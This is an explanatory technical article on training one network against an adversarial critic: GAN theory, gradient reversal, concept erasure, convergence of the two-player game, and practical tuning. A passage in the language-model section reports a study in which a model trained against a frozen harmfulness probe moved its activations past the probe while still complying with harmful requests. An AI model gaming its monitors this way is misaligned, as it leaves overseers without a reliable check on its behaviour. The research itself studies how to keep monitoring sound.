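# Training one neural network against another as a regularizer: adversarial critics in interpretability and alignment

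## How one network can train another

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce a single number called the loss, which measures its errors. For many goals the loss is easy to write down, such as the share of pictures the network labels wrongly. But nobody has a formula for whether a paragraph reads as if a person wrote it, or whether a network's internal activations reveal an author's sex. For properties like these, people can often collect examples and train a second network to recognize the property. The second network's output then becomes part of the first network's loss.

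The main model is the network whose behaviour or internals someone wants to change, and the second network is the critic. A critic may read the main model's outputs or its representation, the vector of activations that it computes for an input at some layer. The critic's contribution to the loss often works as a regularizer, a term that narrows down which solutions training reaches but does not serve the task itself. The problems in this subject arise because training changes the main model in whatever way improves the critic's output, which is only a measurement of the property the critic is meant to measure.

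In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, Schmidhuber (2019) traces the idea of training one network against another to his 1990 work on artificial curiosity, in which one network produces outputs, a second learns to predict their effects, and the first is rewarded for the second's errors. In predictability minimization, which followed in 1991, a predictor learns to guess each unit of a code from the other units, while the encoder learns to make those guesses fail. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) made the idea famous with *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which trains a network that generates samples against one that separates them from real data. The pair is now known as a GAN. They described predictability minimization as "only a regularizer" for a network with some other job, but Schmidhuber replied that the contest was the sole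 training criterion in that method too. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced gradient reversal, which made critics easy to attach to an ordinary network.

"Adversarial training" also refers to a separate technique, training on deliberately perturbed inputs, written X + ρ in *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information* (2024). In that technique, the opponent is the perturbation, not a second network that learns.

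### What a critic can enforce

One use is to remove a concept from a network's representation. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network on tweets to predict labels such as whether the sentiment was positive, while a critic learned to recover the author's race, gender or age from the representation. A critic whose objective is opposite to the main model's is an adversary. They say a concept has leaked if someone can train a classifier to predict it from the representation better than chance, and is guarded otherwise. Concept erasure means changing a representation until a concept is guarded.

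"Nobody" needs a qualification, because any real test covers only some class of classifiers. A representation can be guarded against linear classifiers, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, while nonlinear ones can still recover the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim for protection against all adversaries and find that earlier methods, including the nonlinear ones, don't achieve it. The strictest definition requires the representation to be statistically independent of the concept. A network that outputs the same vector for every input satisfies this perfectly, so *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also requires the chosen representation to keep the most information about the input among all deterministic representations independent of the concept.

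A critic can also enforce that one distribution matches another. In this case the critic is a discriminator, which learns to tell the main model's samples from samples of a target distribution. In a GAN, the target is usually a collection of images. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), the target is human reference answers, and the discriminator learns to tell them from a language model's answers to the same prompts.

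The critic can also force parts of a representation to differ. Two parts overlap if one predicts the other. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) splits an image's representation into a common part and a salient part, and regularizes them with a small two-layer network that predicts the salient part from the common one. Predictability minimization applied the same principle to single units.

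### The joint objective and the reversed gradient

In each of these cases the main model minimizes

T + λR

where T is the task loss, R is the critic term and the weight λ sets how much the critic counts. For concept erasure R is the critic's own loss with a minus sign. Write C for that loss; the main model then minimizes T − λC while the critic minimizes C. A GAN in its original form has no separate task, so the critic term is everything.

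*Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between fitting the critic to the main model's current representation while the main model is fixed, and taking a step on the main model while the critic is fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed k critic steps for each generator step and used k = 1 in their experiments. They noted that training the critic to completion every time would take too much computation and, on a finite data set, would make it overfit.

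*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) gives the smallest example, a two-layer network trained with a critic. The hidden layer computes a representation h, the output layer predicts the task label from h, and the critic predicts from h which of two data sources the input came from. Suppose the hidden layer has a single unit, whose activation for some input is h = 0.8. The output layer multiplies h by 2, the critic multiplies it by 1, and each passes the result through the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Both correct labels are 1, and λ = 0.5. One round of training then runs as follows.

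1. Forward. The task output is sigmoid(1.6) = 0.83 and the critic's output is sigmoid(0.8) = 0.69. Both lean the right way.
2. Errors. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient at each output's weighted sum is the predicted probability minus the label: −0.17 for the task and −0.31 for the critic.
3. Critic update. The gradient for the critic's weight is −0.31 × 0.8 = −0.25. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so the weight grows and the critic reads h more confidently.
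4. Gradients at h. The task sends back −0.17 × 2 = −0.34, and the critic sends back −0.31 × 1 = −0.31. Both signs mean that a larger h would lower the loss in question.
5. Reversal. Before it reaches the hidden layer, the critic's gradient gets multiplied by −λ and becomes +0.155.
6. Hidden-layer update. The sum is −0.34 + 0.155, or about −0.18. The activation still rises, because the task needs it, but the push is little more than half of what the task alone would give.

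If λ were above roughly 1.1, the sum would change sign, and the hidden unit would move in a direction that hurts performance on the task. A larger network can partly avoid this conflict by doing the task with units that carry little information about the concept. How far it can do so depends on how closely the task and the concept are linked in the data.

The gradient reversal layer of Ganin and Lempitsky performs only step 5. It sits between the representation and the critic, passes activations forward unchanged, and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. It has no parameters to learn. Standard software minimizes one loss, so the layer is useful because it lets a single backward pass train the critic to predict the concept and train everything below the layer to make that prediction harder. Without the minus sign, the same code would train the hidden layer to help the critic.

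The two papers on the method apply λ differently, which can cause mistakes when copying the equations. In the 2014 version, the reversal layer multiplies gradients by −λ, and λ doesn't scale the critic's own update. In the later version, the layer multiplies gradients by −1, and λ scales the critic's update as well. Under plain gradient descent, setting λ to 0.1 therefore also reduces the critic's effective learning rate to a tenth.

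Ganin and colleagues show the effect on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of 150 points each. Training used labels for the original crescents but none for a copy rotated by 35 degrees. A standard network with 15 hidden units classified the original points correctly but misclassified some of the rotated ones. The same network, trained against a critic that classified points as original or rotated (λ = 6), classified both sets perfectly.

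### What the best discriminator measures

A GAN's discriminator D assigns to each sample x a probability D(x) that x came from the real data. Let p(x) be the density of the real data and q(x) that of the generator's samples. The discriminator maximizes, and the generator minimizes,

V = E_p[log D(x)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x))]

where E_p and E_q are averages over real and generated samples. Keep the generator fixed and look at one point x. Its contribution to V is p log D + q log(1 − D). The slope of this in D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero exactly when

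D = p/(p + q).

Where real data are three times as dense as generated samples, the best discriminator outputs 0.75. Where the densities agree it outputs one half.

Now put this best D back into V. With m = (p + q)/2 for the even mixture of the two distributions, p/(p + q) is half of p/m, and the first average becomes −log 2 + KL(p‖m). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of two probabilities under the first distribution; it is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions agree. The second average works out the same way with q in place of p. The total is

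V = −log 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, q).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean of those two KL terms. When the discriminator is optimal, the generator therefore minimizes a distance-like quantity, and Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that this quantity reaches its minimum only when q equals p.

The result holds only for the best discriminator. Any other D gives a smaller V, so in practice the generator reduces a lower bound on the divergence, as *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out. If the discriminator is so weak that it outputs one half for everything, V is −log 4, the same value a perfect generator would produce, however bad the samples are.

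### What a failed classifier proves

The same asymmetry affects critics that look for a concept, and there it has a convenient form in bits. The entropy H(Z) of a concept Z is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the representation: one bit for a concept that is present in half the cases. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation h is known. Their difference is the mutual information,

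I(h; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|h),

and erasure in the strict sense means I(h; Z) = 0.

H(Z|h) depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. What one can measure is the critic's cross-entropy CE, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the critic gave to the correct answer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split it into two pieces:

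CE = H(Z|h) + the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the critic's.

The last piece is the critic's own error and cannot be negative. So CE is at least H(Z|h), and

I(h; Z) ≥ H(Z) − CE.

Suppose the concept is balanced, so that H(Z) = 1 bit, and the critic reaches a loss of 0.95 bits. The representation then holds at least 0.05 bits of information about the concept. (A critic that always assigns its guess a probability of 63% and is right 63% of the time has about this loss.) If the loss is 1 bit instead, the bound guarantees only that the information is at least zero, which is always true. Another critic might still find information that this one missed.

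Most software reports cross-entropy in natural-log units, where the chance-level loss for a balanced binary concept is 0.693 rather than 1. The loss must come from examples that the critic did not train on, because a critic can memorize its training set and reach a low loss even when the representation contains no information about the concept.

A critic can fail to predict a concept even when the representation completely determines it. Suppose a representation has two units, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is present exactly when the signs agree. The best linear critic outputs one half for every input and has a loss of 1 bit, but a critic with one hidden layer can easily learn the concept. Theorists call the information that a given class of predictors can extract "usable" information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020)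 gives encryption as the extreme case: an intercepted message has high mutual information with the opponent's plans but is useless to a reader without the key. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) notes that usable information never exceeds mutual information, so finding some proves that the representation contains information about the concept. If one class of predictors can extract none, another class still might.

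This bound is in the wrong direction for removing a concept. Minimizing a quantity safely requires an upper bound on it, and Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) observe in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* that the adversarial method does not provide one. They add that part of the remaining error may come from an adversary short of its optimum, so training the adversary for longer might help. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that if the critic is the best possible one, chance performance on a balanced concept means that no information about the concept remains. But a loss curve does not show whether a critic is the best possible. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary had 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance, when a new classifier that they trained from scratch on the finished representation reached 56.0%.

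The results on discriminators and classifiers are the same result. Let p be the distribution of the representation when the concept is present and q its distribution when the concept is absent. For a balanced concept, the best classifier is again p/(p + q), and its cross-entropy in bits is 1 − JSD(p, q). The mutual information between the representation and the concept therefore equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero exactly when p and q match.

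### Terms for language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates text by sampling from them. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower goal. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads a property from the model's activations. A reward model is a network that scores whole responses, and it is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

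How the critic's score is used to train the model depends on what the critic takes as input. A probe's score is a smooth function of the model's activations, so its gradient can pass directly back into the model. The gradient can't pass back through sampled text, because picking a token is a discrete step. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a gradient from the critic. The model writes several responses, the critic scores them, and training raises the probability of those with higher scores.

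Either route can severely damage a model's other abilities, so most set-ups add a KL penalty, a loss term that keeps the output probabilities close to those of a reference model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains language models on the sum of a probe loss and β times such a penalty. The probe flags harmful or dishonest text, and the penalty replaces the task loss used in the earlier examples.

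Researchers usually evaluate detectors of this kind by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The result depends heavily on the choice of negative examples. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a score for written descriptions of a model's activations. The true description scored higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, an AUROC of 1. When the alternatives were fluent descriptions with one to four falsified claims, it scored higher in only 56% to 64% of comparisons.

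### Equilibrium, convergence and gaming

An equilibrium is a pair of networks in which neither can lower its loss by changing alone. Ganin and Lempitsky call it a saddle point because the shared objective is at a minimum in the main model's parameters and at a maximum in the critic's. Training converges if the parameters settle at one. An equilibrium is local if neither network can lower its loss with a small change, but a larger change might.

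Neither notion guarantees the wanted property. Consider a linear critic paired with the earlier two units, whose signs agree when the concept is present. The critic cannot improve on one half. The main model cannot make the critic worse, because the critic's weights are zero and its output no longer depends on the representation. If the task loss is also at its minimum, this is an equilibrium, even though the representation still fully contains the concept.

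A model games its critic when it scores well without gaining the property the critic was meant to measure. This requires no intention, because gradient descent finds whichever change lowers the loss soonest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives the clearest current example. With a frozen critic, a probe held fixed while the model trained, the activations soon crossed to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the model kept complying with harmful requests. Harmful compliance fell substantially with an updated critic, a probe refitted to the model's current activations after every step. A freshly trained probe could still detect harmfulness in the resulting activations. That would count as failure in concept erasure, but it was welcome here because the aim was to change the model's behavior while keeping the means of monitoring it.

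The convergence proof by Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that training can adjust the generator's distribution directly. Real training adjusts parameters instead, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs states that the result does not apply there. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Padala and Gujar, 2018) lists other questions the proof leaves open, including how much capacity is enough and whether convergence takes a finite number of steps. Later proofs cover gradient descent on both networks with separate learning rates, but Schmidhuber points out that they establish convergence only to local equilibria.

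## Getting the two networks to converge

In practice, each network takes small steps while the other is also changing. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) reduce the problem to two numbers, so that one can work out by hand when training converges.

### The Dirac-GAN

Their example is the Dirac-GAN, named after the distribution that puts all its mass on one point. All the real data sit at 0. The generator has a single parameter θ and places every sample at θ. The discriminator also has a single parameter, ψ, and gives a point x the score D(x) = ψx. The score is the log-odds that x came from the generator, so the sigmoid turns it into a probability. (The discriminator in the previous section output the probability that a sample was real, so the sign is reversed here.) The real data always score 0, and up to a constant the objective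 is

L = log sigmoid(ψθ).

The generator is trained to lower L and the discriminator to raise it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator's output matches the data and the discriminator gives every input the same score.

The slope of log sigmoid(t) at t = 0 is 0.5. Close to the equilibrium, a simultaneous gradient step of size h is therefore

θ ← θ − 0.5hψ
ψ ← ψ + 0.5hθ.

If training starts at θ = 1, ψ = 0 with h = 0.1, the discriminator is flat at first and gives the generator no gradient, so θ stays at 1 while ψ rises to 0.05. After that, θ moves toward the data, but ψ keeps growing as long as θ is positive. When θ reaches 0, the discriminator is at its steepest and pushes θ past 0 to negative values. The discriminator's slope then has to reverse, and the cycle repeats.

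The eigenvalues of the matrix that multiplies (θ, ψ) in these updates, leaving out h, describe the motion. Their real part is the rate at which the distance from the equilibrium grows or shrinks, and their imaginary part is the speed of rotation. Here they are ±0.5i, so the motion is pure rotation. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² would stay constant. A finite step follows the tangent of the circle and lands slightly outside it, multiplying the squared distance by 1 + 0.05² = 1.0025. After 100 steps the pair is about 13% further from the equilibrium than at the start and hasn't quite completed one rotation. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but can't turn it inward. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance grows for every learning rate and every starting point other than the equilibrium.

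Alternating the steps stops the growth, but the pair then circles at a roughly constant distance. Extra discriminator steps don't make the pair converge either. At this learning rate, the linearized system keeps circling with up to 1,600 discriminator steps per generator step and diverges with more.

### Damping the rotation

Nothing in the Dirac-GAN flattens the discriminator once real and generated samples coincide. A zero-centred gradient penalty does. It adds to the discriminator's loss

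(γ/2) × the average of ‖∇D(x)‖²,

where ∇D(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input x, and γ is the penalty weight. In the Dirac-GAN this gradient is just ψ. The discriminator's update becomes ψ ← ψ + h(0.5θ − γψ), and the eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 0.25).

For γ = 0.6, the eigenvalues are −0.3 ± 0.4i. One step of size 0.1 multiplies the distance to equilibrium by √(0.97² + 0.04²) = 0.971 on average, so 100 steps shrink it to roughly 5% of its initial value. Many lemmas in this literature amount to showing that the real part of the eigenvalues is negative.

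The table applies the same formula to other settings. Its last column gives the distance after 100 generator steps of size 0.1, ignoring a modest factor that depends on the starting direction.

| Setting | Eigenvalues | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | ±0.5i | 113% |
| γ = 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.4i | 5% |
| γ = 5 | −0.05 and −4.95 | 60% |
| γ = 0.6, discriminator learning rate four times the generator's | −0.54 and −1.86 | under 1% |

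A heavy penalty removes the rotation but leaves the discriminator so flat that the generator hardly moves. The rotation disappears at γ = 1, which Mescheder and colleagues call the critical value. A faster discriminator helps a lot, but only when there is a penalty.

Unlike the Dirac-GAN, most main models in this subject have a task loss. Suppose a task loss of 0.05(θ − 1)² pulls θ toward 1 while the critic pulls it toward 0. The task loss adds some damping. Without a gradient penalty, the equilibrium is at θ = 0 and ψ = 0.2, because the critic needs a nonzero slope ψ to hold θ at 0 against the task loss. A zero-centred gradient penalty penalizes this slope, so the equilibrium moves to about θ = 0.20 with γ = 0.6 and about θ = 0.02 with γ = 0.06. When the task and the critic conflict, a stabilizing penalty therefore also weakens the constraint the critic enforces, and γ should be no larger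 than stability requires.

### Which methods converge locally

A training method converges locally if it reaches the equilibrium whenever it starts close enough. The Dirac-GAN shows that unregularized GANs don't always converge locally. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that they do when the real and generated distributions both have densities that spread over the whole space. Image distributions probably don't meet this condition, since images occupy a thin surface in the space of all pixel values. The loss doesn't stop the discriminator from keeping a slope at right angles to this surface, and that slope pushes the generator off the data.

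Wasserstein GANs (WGANs) also fail on this example. They replace the log-probabilities with the difference between the critic's average scores on real and generated samples, and they limit how steep the critic can be. The best critic then has the steepest allowed slope, and that slope changes sign when θ crosses 0. A fixed number of critic steps between generator updates isn't enough to make this switch. Mescheder and colleagues note that a WGAN does converge if the critic trains to completion before every generator update, but this is rarely practical.

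WGAN-GP, a popular variant, penalizes the critic when the length of its gradient differs from 1. This one-centred penalty keeps the critic steep even after the generator has matched the data, which can prevent convergence. In *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty μ-Wasserstein GAN*, Kim, Park and Hwang (2018) trace this problem to the unsquared length of the gradient, which has no derivative at zero and makes the updates jump there. They prove that a WGAN with a squared, zero-centred penalty is locally stable under suitable assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) still uses a one-centred penalty, because the critic's score estimates the Wasserstein distance only if the critic's slope stays within a limit.

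Instance noise, which means adding Gaussian noise to real and generated samples alike, works in the Dirac-GAN for much the same reason as the zero-centred penalty: it gives the discriminator a reason to flatten. For general networks, Mescheder and colleagues prove local convergence with a zero-centred penalty on real samples (R1) or on generated samples (R2). The proof needs these assumptions:

- Some setting of the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, and the matching discriminator scores 0 on the data and in a small neighbourhood around them.
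- The loss function has a non-zero slope and negative curvature at 0, as the logistic loss does.
- The discriminator is expressive enough to detect every small departure from the real distribution, and the sets of equivalent solutions are smooth.
- Learning rates are small enough, and training starts close enough to a solution.

In the Dirac-GAN with γ = 0.6, any step size below 2.4 is small enough for convergence. Real networks have many eigenvalues, and a single one with a large imaginary part and a small real part can make the required step size impractically small.

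A method that fails the local test can still work well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, WGAN-GP achieved image-quality scores similar to those of R1 and R2. Mescheder and colleagues suggest that it may circle so close to the solution that the pictures still look fine, or that it may settle at a different kind of equilibrium that a linear discriminator can't represent. On all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, training soon collapsed without regularization but remained stable with R1.

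Other methods damp the generator. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) penalizes the generator for moving away from a running average of its past versions. In the Dirac-GAN, this too gives every eigenvalue a negative real part.

### R3GAN: stability and variety together

Convergence near a solution doesn't help if training never gets near one. GANs often suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample found in the data. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, blame the shape of the usual loss. It only asks the discriminator to separate real from generated samples, and if one boundary can do that, the generator can move all its samples just past the boundary and stop. Their model, R3GAN, uses an existing "relativistic" loss that scores each generated sample against a real one:

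L = average of f(D(generated) − D(real)), with f(t) = log sigmoid(t).

This puts a boundary near every real sample, so ignoring part of the data costs the generator something. The relativistic loss does nothing for the rotation, however. The real data in the Dirac-GAN score 0, so subtracting their score changes nothing and the pair still goes around in circles. Huang and colleagues prove that adding R1 or R2 restores local convergence, under nearly the same assumptions as before. (Their appendix prints the eigenvalue formula without the square on the slope of f; the version above is the correct one.)

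The ablation used StackedMNIST, a set of digit images with 1,000 equally common kinds. KL measures how far the generator's mix of kinds is from an even mix, so lower is better.

| Loss | Kinds produced | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | diverged | – |
| Classic, R1 only | diverged | – |

R1 alone is sufficient for local convergence according to the theorems, but training with only R1 diverged early for both losses, and no γ between 0.1 and 100 prevented this. In both cases, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded. Early in training, generated samples are far from real ones, so a penalty on real samples does little to control the discriminator near the generated ones.

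R3GAN's image quality comes more from its modern network architecture than from its new loss. Huang and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better, on 256-pixel photographs of faces. StyleGAN2, the model they started from, scored 7.52, and 12.46 after they removed its many special features. The new loss improved this only to 11.65. Modern network architectures then brought it down to 7.05, though Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made it possible to use them.

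### Learning rates and the sharpness of the critic

*Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) derives exact eigenvalues for a richer critic. This critic is a kernel method, which builds its score from bumps centred on the samples. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel methods. The kernel width σ sets how broad the bumps are, and a narrow kernel lets the critic change its score over short distances. The analysis assumes that the real points are too far apart for their bumps to overlap.

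Write r for the weight of the penalty on the critic's overall size. Near a real point that still has less generated than real mass, training is stable if

critic learning rate < 2/r and generator learning rate < rσ².

The second condition is more useful. Halving the kernel width cuts the highest learning rate guaranteed to be safe for the generator to a quarter, so a sharper critic calls for a lower learning rate in the main model. Stronger regularization permits a higher learning rate for the main model but requires a lower one for the critic. These conditions are sufficient, so training that doesn't meet them may still converge.

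When generated and real mass match exactly, a narrow enough kernel always makes the two networks oscillate as they converge. This isn't necessarily bad, because most of the fastest settings in the paper's simulations oscillated. Narrowing the kernel also speeds up convergence, but only to a point. When learning rates are small, r eventually determines the speed of convergence, and narrowing the kernel further doesn't increase it.

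### Where the guarantees stop

All of these results describe what happens close to an equilibrium, but some games don't have one. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, consider normally distributed data with a standard deviation above 1 and a linear generator whose regularization limits its spread to 1. The best critic rewards samples far from the centre because the generator produces too few of them. If that critic were then fixed, the generator could do better by shifting its whole distribution to one side, so the pair isn't at equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that no equilibrium exists here for the classic GAN or, in one dimension, for the WGAN.

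An equilibrium can fail to exist because the generator can't match its target. A main model with its own task loss often can't match its target either. A mismatch doesn't always rule out an equilibrium, though. The WGAN still has one when the data are narrower than the generator's minimum spread. Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker notion, the proximal equilibrium, which lets the critic re-optimize within a neighbourhood before we check whether the generator could improve. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) builds a convergence measure on this notion.

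Even when a solution exists, finding it may take too long. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proved that finding approximate local solutions is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method; the most famous is computing a Nash equilibrium. The proof needed constraints that link the two players' choices, which two networks in training don't have. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) showed that the problem is still hard when each player independently picks numbers between 0 and 1. Ordinary minimization is much easier because the loss keeps falling and so measures progress, whereas with two opposed players no single quantity has to fall.

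These are worst-case results, and they don't show that any particular critic set-up is hard to train. But recent work has also found problems in some special cases that looked promising. One is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, which means, roughly, that a player whose gradient is zero can't do any better. Gradient descent-ascent can fail to converge even under this condition, according to *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026). *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) finds that the standard method is slower than it could be when the critic's problem satisfies the condition, in an analysis that lets the user tune the ratio of learning rates.

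### Choosing the settings

No theorem covers a whole training run, so practitioners have to choose the settings by observing one. R3GAN is a sensible starting point. It applies a penalty to both kinds of sample and uses small learning rates and an optimizer without momentum. It also omits batch normalization, which would make one sample's score depend on the others in its batch. The two distributions are furthest apart early in training, so Huang and colleagues also start with a large γ and lower it during that phase. Language models need further precautions, such as a warm-up for the critic and a buffer of old samples.

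The usual default is one critic step per model step. More critic steps, or a higher critic learning rate, bring the critic closer to its optimum, where the results about divergences and information apply. You can test whether the critic lags behind the main model by pausing the main model, training a copy of the critic further, and checking the copy's loss on held-out examples. If that loss drops a lot, the main model has been training against an outdated critic.

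**Learning-rate ratio.** Once a penalty is in place, it is reasonable to set the critic's learning rate several times higher than the main model's. If oscillations widen, the main model's rate is the first thing to cut, especially with a sharp critic.

**Penalty weight.** Mescheder and colleagues used values of γ between 1 and 10, but these don't transfer directly to activations. If a layer's activations are ten times larger, an equivalent critic has a gradient ten times smaller, and the same γ gives a penalty a hundredth the size. Normalizing the activations first is safer, as is logging the penalty next to the rest of the critic's loss, which *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) does for a one-centred penalty with weights from 1 to 20. The penalty also adds computation to each critic update, because it requires differentiating a gradient.

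**Critic capacity.** The convergence proofs require a critic that can detect every small deviation, but a critic with too much capacity memorizes its samples. Testing the critic on held-out examples distinguishes memorization from too little capacity.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses swing in a steady cycle | Undamped rotation | Add a zero-centred penalty or raise γ; more critic steps alone won't fix it |
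| The swings get wider | Steps too large for the damping | Lower the main model's learning rate, then the critic's |
| The critic's gradient explodes on generated samples | Penalty covers real samples only | Penalize both kinds of sample |
| Critic near chance, but a copy does better after more training | Critic lags behind | More critic steps or a higher critic learning rate |
| Critic near chance even after more training, but a larger critic succeeds | Too little capacity | Enlarge the critic |
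| Critic accurate on its training samples, poor on new ones | Memorization | More data, a smaller critic or fewer critic steps |
| No oscillation, but the main model hardly moves | Penalty too heavy | Lower γ |
| Critic almost always right, and the main model receives almost no gradient | Saturated loss | Train the generator to raise the log-probability of "real" instead of lowering that of "generated" |
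| Samples lack variety | Mode collapse | Use a relativistic loss with both penalties |

In concept erasure, the two kinds of sample are representations with and without the concept. A high weight on the critic term in the main model's loss also makes erasure training less stable.

### Why a settled run can still have failed

Training can settle because the critic is too weak to find the concept, as with the earlier linear critic. For this reason, the convergence proofs assume an expressive critic.

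A run can also look settled even though the critic's score would be unreliable if the critic stopped training. Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three standard kinds of GAN on two image sets for 200,000 generator steps, then froze each critic and trained only the generator for another 10,000. In all six cases, the generator's loss fell rapidly while its pictures got much worse. The generators had been good only because the critic kept updating alongside them. Anyone who uses the final critic as a fixed reward or filter faces the same problem.

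Solving the game perfectly wouldn't guarantee that the generator has learned the target distribution either. In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) assume that a certain simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists, a standard assumption in cryptography. From it they construct small generator networks whose output is far from the target distribution, although no critic network of polynomial size and limited slope can detect the difference. Training a new critic of the same kind from scratch would therefore not reveal the problem.

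## Removing a concept with an adversarial classifier

Adversarial concept erasure is easy to set up and usually removes part of the concept, but the adversary's accuracy during training is a poor measure of how much remains.

### The procedure

An encoder computes the representation, and a task classifier and an adversary both read it. A gradient reversal layer with weight λ sits in front of the adversary, so a single backward pass trains all three. In practice:

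1. Collect examples that have both labels, and balance them so that every combination of task label and concept label is equally common. Otherwise the task label alone partly predicts the concept.
2. Choose the layer or layers that the adversary reads. The usual choice is the last layer before the output.
3. Choose the adversary's capacity. One hidden layer, as wide as the task classifier's, is a common start. A linear adversary can only be expected to protect against linear attackers.
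4. Start with λ = 1. If task accuracy stays at chance for many epochs, λ is too high.
5. At several checkpoints, freeze the encoder and train a fresh attacker on its representations. Among the checkpoints with acceptable task accuracy, keep the one with the least leakage.

Stopping training when the adversary's accuracy falls to chance doesn't work, even though it requires nothing extra. The experiments below show why.

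An adversary's effect can depend a lot on which layer it is attached to. Klochkov and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with background stripes whose angle depended on the digit, and tested them on digits without stripes. With an adversary on the last layer before the output, two networks reached up to 98% accuracy, but a third, whose middle layers were much wider than its later ones, reached only 84%. Adding an adversary at its widest middle layer raised that to about 98%. They recommend attaching adversaries to most layers whose output is much larger than the next layer's.

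Klochkov and colleagues use the squared length of a linear adversary's weight vector as their critic term, on the idea that a long vector means the concept is strongly encoded. An encoder can shorten this vector by scaling up its activations without removing the concept, so they normalize the layer's output first. The method failed on a standard benchmark of water bird and land bird photographs, in which the background correlates with the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 68.2%, compared with 85.5% under ordinary training. They suggest that low-level features are harder to remove because they are deeply ingrained in the representation.

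### The experiment on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg exposed the problem with the adversary's accuracy in 2018. Their two tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment, which they labeled using its emojis, and whether the tweet mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and mentions from the text. The concepts to remove were the tweet author's race, gender and age. The race labels came from an earlier model that used the author's location and choice of words, so dialect predicts them unusually well. A network trained directly to predict race reached 83.9% accuracy.

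The encoder was a one-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word, with 300 units. The task classifier and the adversary each had one hidden layer of 300 units. Each data set had about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced so that chance accuracy was 50% for every label. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained an attacker on the same tweets, using the same architecture as the adversary.

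| Task and concept | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training | Task accuracy without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage in the best case and about a sixth in the worst. In every case, the adversary's own accuracy was close to 50%.

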